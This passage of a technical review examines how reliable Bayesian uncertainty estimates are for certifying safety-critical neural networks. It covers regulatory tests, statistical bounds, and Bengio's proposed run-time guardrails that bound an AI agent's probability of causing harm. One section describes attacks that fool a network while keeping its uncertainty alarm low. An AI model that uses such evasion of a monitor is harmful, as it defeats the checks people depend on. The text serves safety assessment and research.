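The formulas for splitting uncertainty always produce an epistemic and an aleatoric number, but these labels are correct only if the posterior and the model class are correct. Suppose the answer to a question is certain, but the architecture is too simple to find it, and every weight draw gives a probability of 0.6. The formulas then give an aleatoric variance of 0.24 and an epistemic variance of zero, although a better model would remove all the uncertainty. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues make the same point about mutual information, where errors shared by all ensemble members end up in the supposedly aleatoric part.

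The estimates can also err in the other direction. The networks with random activation functions described earlier varied more in noisy regions as well as in regions without data. Fellaji and Pennerath found that, with very few training images, epistemic uncertainty was about the same for correctly and wrongly classified images, so it gave almost no information about errors.

Benchmarks often judge an epistemic score by whether it detects mistakes or unfamiliar inputs. These tests are useful, but they do not show that the score correctly separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, since total uncertainty can also detect mistakes and unfamiliar inputs. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty methods, adds active learning to its benchmark. In active learning, the model chooses which examples people should label. If its epistemic score is high for examples that are merely noisy,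 labels are wasted on examples that improve the model little. Active learning is therefore a more direct test of the separation, though still an indirect one.

For now, it seems safer to treat the epistemic uncertainty estimate as a score that may help rank inputs than as a measurement of how large that uncertainty is. Using it as a measurement requires evidence from the same kind of model and data, such as pairs of independent labels.

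### Deliberate attacks

Images altered in a deliberate attack are chosen to deceive the network, unlike those in a benchmark. Researchers initially hoped that Bayesian networks would detect these attacks too. *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (2017) found that attacks could fool Bayesian networks, but that the networks' uncertainty rose with the strength of the attack, and suggested using this rise to detect attacks. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) lists several experiments in which Bayesian networks resisted attacks better than ordinary ones. Robustness has also been proved, but only against attacks that follow the network's gradient, and only in the limit of large networks and unlimited data.

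An attacker who takes the alarm into account can search for an input that gives both a wrong answer and a low uncertainty score, because the score is a function of the input, just like the prediction. The 2022 paper acknowledges that suitably designed attacks easily fool such detectors.

The simple attacks by Feng and colleagues, described earlier, also worked against Bayesian networks in a third use, recognising unfamiliar kinds of images. They succeeded even when the networks used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, so a poor approximation of the posterior is probably not the only reason they work. Low uncertainty is therefore not evidence that an input is free of tampering, and taking more weight draws does not change that.

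### Where the estimates help

Bayesian methods and ensembles still have advantages on familiar data and under moderate shift, but the size of the advantage depends on the baseline. On the altered CIFAR-10 images, the ensemble's upper-quartile calibration error was 62% lower than an ordinary network's, but only 39% lower than a network's with temperature scaling, which needs no extra passes.

Izmailov and colleagues tested how well their reference detects unfamiliar images, compared with an ensemble and two detectors designed for that task. The table gives the AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

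| Method | Unfamiliar images from CIFAR-100 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| ODIN, a special-purpose detector | 0.858 | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis, a special-purpose detector | 0.882 | 0.991 |

The Bayesian reference was slightly better than the ensemble, but the best special-purpose detector beat both. The test used the top class's average probability, so it shows the value of averaging, not of a separate epistemic score. For language models, there is some evidence that disagreement itself is useful. In the larger public models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested, disagreement was a better predictor than a single model's entropy of where a model fell short of a stronger reference model.

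Abstention is the most practical use of uncertainty estimates, because a system that declines its most doubtful cases only needs to rank cases well. Kirsch split pretrained image classifiers into parts, each using a different area of the picture, and ranked pictures by how much the parts' predictions differed. For ResNet classifiers split into 49 parts, this ranking identified errors better overall than the original network's entropy. After temperature scaling, it was better only among pictures with low uncertainty.

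Abstaining on low-confidence predictions can also leave many errors. Ovadia and colleagues mixed DNA sequences from familiar and unfamiliar bacteria and kept only predictions with at least 90% confidence. Even with the best method, an ensemble, fewer than 65% of the kept predictions were correct.

### Checks for a certifier

No single test covers all four sources of error, so a certifier has to combine several.

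| Check | What it can reveal | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration on held-out data | Too much or too little confidence on familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs, small subgroups and the epistemic share |
| Calibration on altered data | Confidence that stays high as accuracy falls | Alterations that nobody thought to include |
| Comparison with a reference posterior | A poor approximation | Whether the prior and model class are right |
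| Retraining with new seeds | Uncertainty that depends on one training run | Mistakes that every run shares |
| Simulated problems with known answers | A spread of the wrong size | Whether real data behave like the simulation |
| Attacks on the prediction and the score together | An alarm that an attacker can avoid | Stronger attacks |

Calibration on held-out data is the easiest check to run, but it is easy to overrate. A classifier that ignores its input and always reports how common each class is will be perfectly calibrated but useless. The check also has sampling error. Among 100 predictions made with 90% confidence, the share of correct ones has a standard error of 0.03. Reducing this to 0.01 takes 900 labelled examples at that level of confidence, and drawing more weight samples does not reduce the number of labels needed.

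Computing a reference posterior is realistic only for small networks. Even there, close agreement with the reference is not enough to approve a method, because the reference itself performed poorly on altered images. For a large network, the certifier can compare the method with a few independently trained networks. If those networks disagree much more than networks drawn from the method's posterior do, that posterior is probably too narrow.

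Data from the conditions of use are the most valuable because they test the whole system at once. They should include difficult conditions, with those results reported separately, since an average over all inputs can hide a group on which the network is confidently wrong. The certifier should also fix the temperature, the prior and any cutoff for abstention before looking at the results. Otherwise the developer can tune the spread until it passes, and the test data no longer provide an independent check.

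## What safety certification asks for and what these methods can supply

After these checks, an assessor knows how reliable the uncertainty estimates are, but still has to decide whether the whole system is safe enough to use. A low estimated failure rate is not enough to decide this. The assessor also needs to know which conditions the system must handle, whether the tests resemble them, how often the system is allowed to fail, and what happens when its predictions are uncertain.

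| What the assessor needs | Example for automatic emergency braking | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| An operating domain | Paved roads, day and night, no snow | A decision by the developer and the regulator |
| An acceptable failure rate | At most one missed pedestrian in a million encounters | A public decision about risk |
| Evidence that the tests represent use | Test scenes in proportion to when and where people drive | Data from the road |
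| A rule for abstention | If the camera is in doubt, rely on radar | The design, with its own tests |

More samples cannot make up for unrepresentative tests. Suppose the braking system misses 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 2% by night. If night scenes make up 5% of the tests but 20% of real driving, the measured failure rate will be about 0.2%, while the true rate is nearly 0.5%.

### Positions in aviation and road transport

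According to *Bounding the Black Box*, aviation already limits the failure probability of a critical function, such as flight control, to $10^{-9}$ per operating hour. Conventional flight software must also follow a fully traceable development process, which is hard to apply to a neural network because nobody can review its learned weights line by line.

In late 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. The specifications cover AI systems that assist people or work together with them, according to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to the rules of individual aviation domains.

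An earlier report by EASA and the company Daedalean includes both uncertainty estimation and inputs unlike the training data in the safety assessment. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) uses uncertainty estimates to detect errors while a system runs. Its main example is a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from a camera image. The uncertainty estimates must pass calibration tests, both overall and within groups of inputs that share a feature.

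ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) describes properties that a developer can use to argue for "the absence of unreasonable risk". It does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. It includes both quantitative targets and qualitative arguments in the safety case, and covers requirements for managing uncertainty, the design of thresholds, and re-evaluation during operation. ISO has listed the document as due for revision since February 2026.

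Uncertainty therefore has a recognised role in both fields, but a developer who wants to rely on a Bayesian network would probably still have to justify the choice of posterior, the number of draws and the cutoff for abstention.

### A statistical test against a regulator's limit

The main legal frameworks for AI require acceptable risk but do not define it in numbers. To fill this gap, *Bounding the Black Box* (April 2026) proposes that a public authority set the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances that the system must withstand. The developer would then apply a test called RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) to single inputs, and its extension gRoMA to a whole category, such as pictures of pedestrians.

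1. Draw pictures at random from the operating domain and keep those that the network classifies correctly.
2. Make random altered copies of each picture, and record the network's highest confidence in a wrong class for every copy.
3. Test whether these confidences follow a normal distribution. If they do not, transform the scale and test again.
4. Use the fitted normal curve to calculate the probability that the confidence in a wrong class crosses a failure threshold.
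5. Average these probabilities over the pictures and add a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. The network passes if the total is no higher than the authority's limit.

The normal curve can be used to estimate a tiny probability from few copies, but only by extrapolation. For a failure probability of $10^{-9}$, the threshold lies six standard deviations above the mean, and 1,000 copies will rarely include one beyond four. The normality test therefore checks the middle of the curve and provides little evidence about its tail. If one copy in a million failed for some unrelated reason, the true failure probability would be a thousand times the $10^{-9}$ limit, but a set of 1,000 copies would include no such failure 99.9% of the time.

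Existing comparisons with exact results are too coarse to check the tail. In a test on text with random typing errors, RoMA estimated a robustness of 94.44%, and an exhaustive count gave 94.61%. The estimate is good enough for many purposes, but the difference of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times a limit of $10^{-9}$.

The paper illustrates the scheme with an emergency braking system and a limit of $10^{-9}$ per operating hour, but gives no sample count or measured failure rate. The next table shows how many pictures the Hoeffding margin requires at 99% confidence in the best case, when the estimated failure probability is zero for every picture. The last column gives the zero-failure count for comparison.

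| Limit on the failure probability | Pictures needed with Hoeffding's inequality | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23,026 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2.3 million | 4,603 |
| One in a million | 2.3 trillion | 4.6 million |
| One in a billion | 2.3 billion billion | 4.6 billion |

Processing the Hoeffding count of pictures for the aviation limit would take about 73,000 years at a million pictures per second, even without the altered copies. If the averaged probabilities were all zero, a betting bound on them could reduce the number to 4.6 billion pictures. A computer could process that many, but collecting that many independent, representative pictures of pedestrians is probably not feasible.

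The limit is also a rate per hour, while the test measures failures per picture. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 an hour. If any single misread picture could cause an accident, the limit per picture would be about $10^{-14}$. A real braking system uses many pictures before it acts, so the developer needs a model of how errors on those pictures combine.

The proposal partly addresses exposure by dividing the total risk among conditions such as glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise:

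$$\sum_i \omega_i\,p_i \le 10^{-9},$$

where $p_i$ is the failure probability in condition $i$ and $\omega_i$ is how often the vehicle meets that condition. If glare occurs in a tenth of all driving hours and receives half the risk budget, its limit is $5\times10^{-9}$ per hour of glare.

The certificate does not cover some failures. The test uses only pictures that the network classifies correctly, so it excludes a pedestrian whom the network misses in the unaltered picture. The certificate also covers only random disturbances, so it gives no guarantee against deliberate attacks. If the confidences do not fit a normal curve, the developer may narrow the range of disturbances until they do and mark the rest as uncertified. The authority then has to decide whether the smaller range is still useful.

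A developer whose network fails may retrain it and try again. If ten unacceptable versions each have a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is nearly 10%. The authority must therefore count the attempts and divide the error level among them, as a tester must when checking one network repeatedly.

### Ten networks from the same training method

Retraining a network with the same method can change its robustness. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits and ten to detect frost in pictures of Mars. The networks in each group differed only in their seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training.

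The table shows the average share of test images for which the verifier α,β-CROWN proved that no change of up to a given size per pixel would alter the network's answer, along with the standard deviation across the ten networks. Each network was tested on 100 images.

| Task | Largest change per pixel | Average share proved | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
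| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The standard deviation of the networks' accuracy was only 0.06 points for digits and 0.2 points for frost. This contrast arises partly because Le and Cao stopped training each network when it reached a set accuracy. The verifier also had at most five minutes per image, so some of the variation may reflect how easy the networks are to verify rather than how robust they are.

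A proof about one of these networks holds only for that network's particular weights. It does not carry over to a network trained with another seed, even if the two are equally accurate, so a retrained network needs a new certificate.

A regulator might prefer to certify the training method, so that every network it produces is acceptable. Each training run is then one draw. If ten runs out of ten produce an acceptable network, the zero-failure formula shows with 95% confidence only that more than 74% of all runs would do so. Showing that more than 90% would do so takes 29 acceptable runs in a row. Testing each network on more images cannot replace these runs, and neither can weight draws from a Laplace approximation, which stay close to a single trained network.

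Developers might instead train ten networks and submit the best one. Le and Cao call this unsound because it turns the seed into a setting that the developer tunes on the test results. The proofs for the chosen network are still correct, but its share of proved images probably overestimates the share for new images. For a sampling-based certificate, the developer can choose the network on one set of inputs and certify it on fresh ones. Alternatively, the developer can run the same test on all ten networks at a tenth of the error level. For a failure limit of 1% at 95% confidence, the stricter level raises the number of failure-free runs needed per network from 299 to 528.

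To test whether a good seed stays good, they split the 100 images into two halves and compared the networks' results on each. The correlation between the halves was at least 0.97 for digits but fell to 0.31 for frost at one size of change. With only ten networks, a correlation of 0.31 is compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 0.8, so the frost results don't show whether a good seed keeps its advantage.

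### A bound from the most cautious plausible theory

No test set can include every situation that a capable AI system might face. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others have therefore proposed checking each action while the system runs. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts with a set of theories about the world, one of which is true. Each theory has a posterior weight and predicts how likely an action is to cause harm.

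| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Weight × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1% | 0.007 |
| B | 0.25 | 2% | 0.005 |
| C | 0.05 | 60% | 0.030 |

The posterior average is 4.2%, but if C is true, the real risk is 60%. One of their bounds uses the theory with the largest product of weight and harm, which here is C, and so gives 60%. If the observations are independent and come from an unchanging distribution, this bound is correct once there are enough of them, but the proof does not establish how many are enough.

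Another bound also works when observations depend on each other, as they do when an agent's actions affect what it sees next. It ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all higher-ranked theories. The bound is the highest probability of harm among the theories kept.

The proof uses the fact that the inverse of the true theory's weight cannot rise on average, much as the betting argument for confidence sequences does with its own quantity. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's weight therefore never falls below $\delta$ times its prior probability. If $\alpha$ is smaller than that product, then with the same probability the true theory stays in the set and the bound holds at every step.

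In the example, suppose the three theories started with equal priors and $\delta=0.1$. Then $\alpha$ must be below 0.033, so C stays in the set and the bound is 60%. Setting $\alpha=0.1$ would remove C and lower the bound to 2%, but the guarantee would no longer hold.

Bengio and colleagues tested this on a simulated agent that chooses among ten options, where too large a reward causes an explosion. With 1,024 equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee required an $\alpha$ below 0.00005. With very small values of $\alpha$, the safeguard rejected almost every action. With large values, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing harm. Values in between gave results similar to the plain posterior average.

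The simulation was small enough to compute the posterior exactly. For a neural network, the theories would be settings of the weights, and a continuous prior gives each setting a probability of zero. Rounding the weights would make the prior probability of the true setting positive, but so small that almost every theory would stay in the set.

A cautious bound based on the maximum can also need far more weight draws than the posterior average does. A theory with a posterior weight of 0.001 will be missing from a sample of 50 draws about 95% of the time. Leaving it out changes the average by at most about 0.001, but could lower the maximum from 100% to 1%.

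Bengio points out in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that more computation can bring the estimates closer to the true posterior without more data. He lists how to correct for the remaining approximation error among the open problems.

### Averaging over explanations

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a design that relies on the posterior average. One model, the Predictor, would learn to estimate the posterior probability that a statement is true, and a second, the Explainer, would suggest possible explanations. If the question is whether a medicine is safe, one explanation might be that it damages the liver, and another that the reported illnesses had a different cause. The Predictor judges how probable these explanations are and averages its answer over several sampled sets of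 them.

More samples make this average more precise, but they cannot include an explanation that the Explainer never suggests. The design therefore adds a margin for approximation error. If the Predictor's estimate $Q$ is within $\delta$ of the posterior probability $P$, then

$$Q < h-\delta \quad\text{implies}\quad P < h.$$

For a risk limit $h$ of 1% and an error $\delta$ of 0.4 percentage points, the estimate must be below 0.6%.

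The difficulty is finding $\delta$. Bengio and colleagues assume that more computation can make the error as small as necessary, but they leave measuring it to future work, so nobody can yet say whether a margin of 0.4 points would be enough. The margin also covers only the gap between the Predictor and the posterior, not any error in the posterior itself that comes from the data or the prior.

The system withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold:

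$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{release}}}{1-p_{\text{release}}}-\ln\frac{p_{\text{withhold}}}{1-p_{\text{withhold}}}\;\ge\;\text{threshold}.$$

With a threshold of 0.1 on the rise in log-odds, the system withholds an answer that raises the risk from 0.1% to 0.2% (a rise of 0.69) but releases one that raises it from 50% to 50.1% (a rise of 0.004), although both add the same amount of risk. The rule also assumes that withholding is the safe choice, which may be false in an emergency.

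Small increases can add up. If 100 answers each raise the log-odds by 0.05 and their effects add, every answer passes, but together they raise the risk from 0.1% to about 13%. The paper acknowledges this problem and treats a limit on the total risk as a separate assumption.

Its main theorem instead shows that the probability of training producing a dangerous Predictor is at most $C\times R$. Here $R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with a similar training loss, and $C$ limits how much training can increase that share. The paper argues that dangerous Predictors are rare because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In one illustration, 10,000 errors with a probability of 1% each would all occur with a probability of $10^{-20{,}000}$.

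That figure assumes independent errors, which the theorem does not require. One network's errors come from the same weights, so they may well occur together. According to the paper, neither $C$ nor $R$ can be computed directly in practice, so the theorem does not yet give an assessor a number to compare with a limit.

### Certification evidence or run-time monitor

The best argument for admitting Bayesian uncertainty as certification evidence is that testing alone cannot show that a system meets the strictest limits. An assessor who refuses all other evidence would have to reject every neural network in a critical role, including those that would make people safer. Knowledge from physics or from earlier versions of a system is evidence too, and a prior includes it systematically. Sampling the network's weights may also reveal uncertainty about conditions missing from the test set.

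The objection is that the prior can end up providing nearly all the evidence. Suppose the prior density of the failure rate $p$ is proportional to $(1-p)^{b-1}$. After $n$ failure-free runs, the posterior probability that $p$ exceeds a limit $p_0$ is

$$P(p>p_0)=(1-p_0)^{\,n+b},$$

so the prior counts as $b$ additional failure-free runs. Being 99% sure that $p$ is below one in a billion takes about 4,605 million runs in total. A developer with one million real runs would need a prior worth the other 4,604 million, and the assessor would in effect be certifying the prior.

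A posterior over network weights has the same weakness in a less visible form, since its spread depends partly on the developer's choices.

A run-time monitor needs less trust, because an assessor can test it without assuming the posterior is correct. The test treats the network, the uncertainty score, the cutoff and the fallback as a single system. Suppose the network is wrong on 100 of 10,000 fresh inputs and the monitor flags 90 of those errors. By the Clopper–Pearson bound, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that unflagged errors occur on fewer than 0.17% of inputs. The assessor also needs a limit on false alarms, since a monitor that flags everything would never miss an error. The fallback needs its own test, because a car that stops whenever the monitor flags a camera image can cause accidents.

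This bound holds only for inputs like those in the test. Unfamiliar conditions, where a monitor would be most useful, need separate tests, and those tests will never cover every condition. Even so, the monitor's role is easier to justify at present, because the assessor can count its mistakes. The developer should fix the number of weight draws, or the stopping rule that sets it, before the test begins, because changing it later could change which errors the monitor catches.
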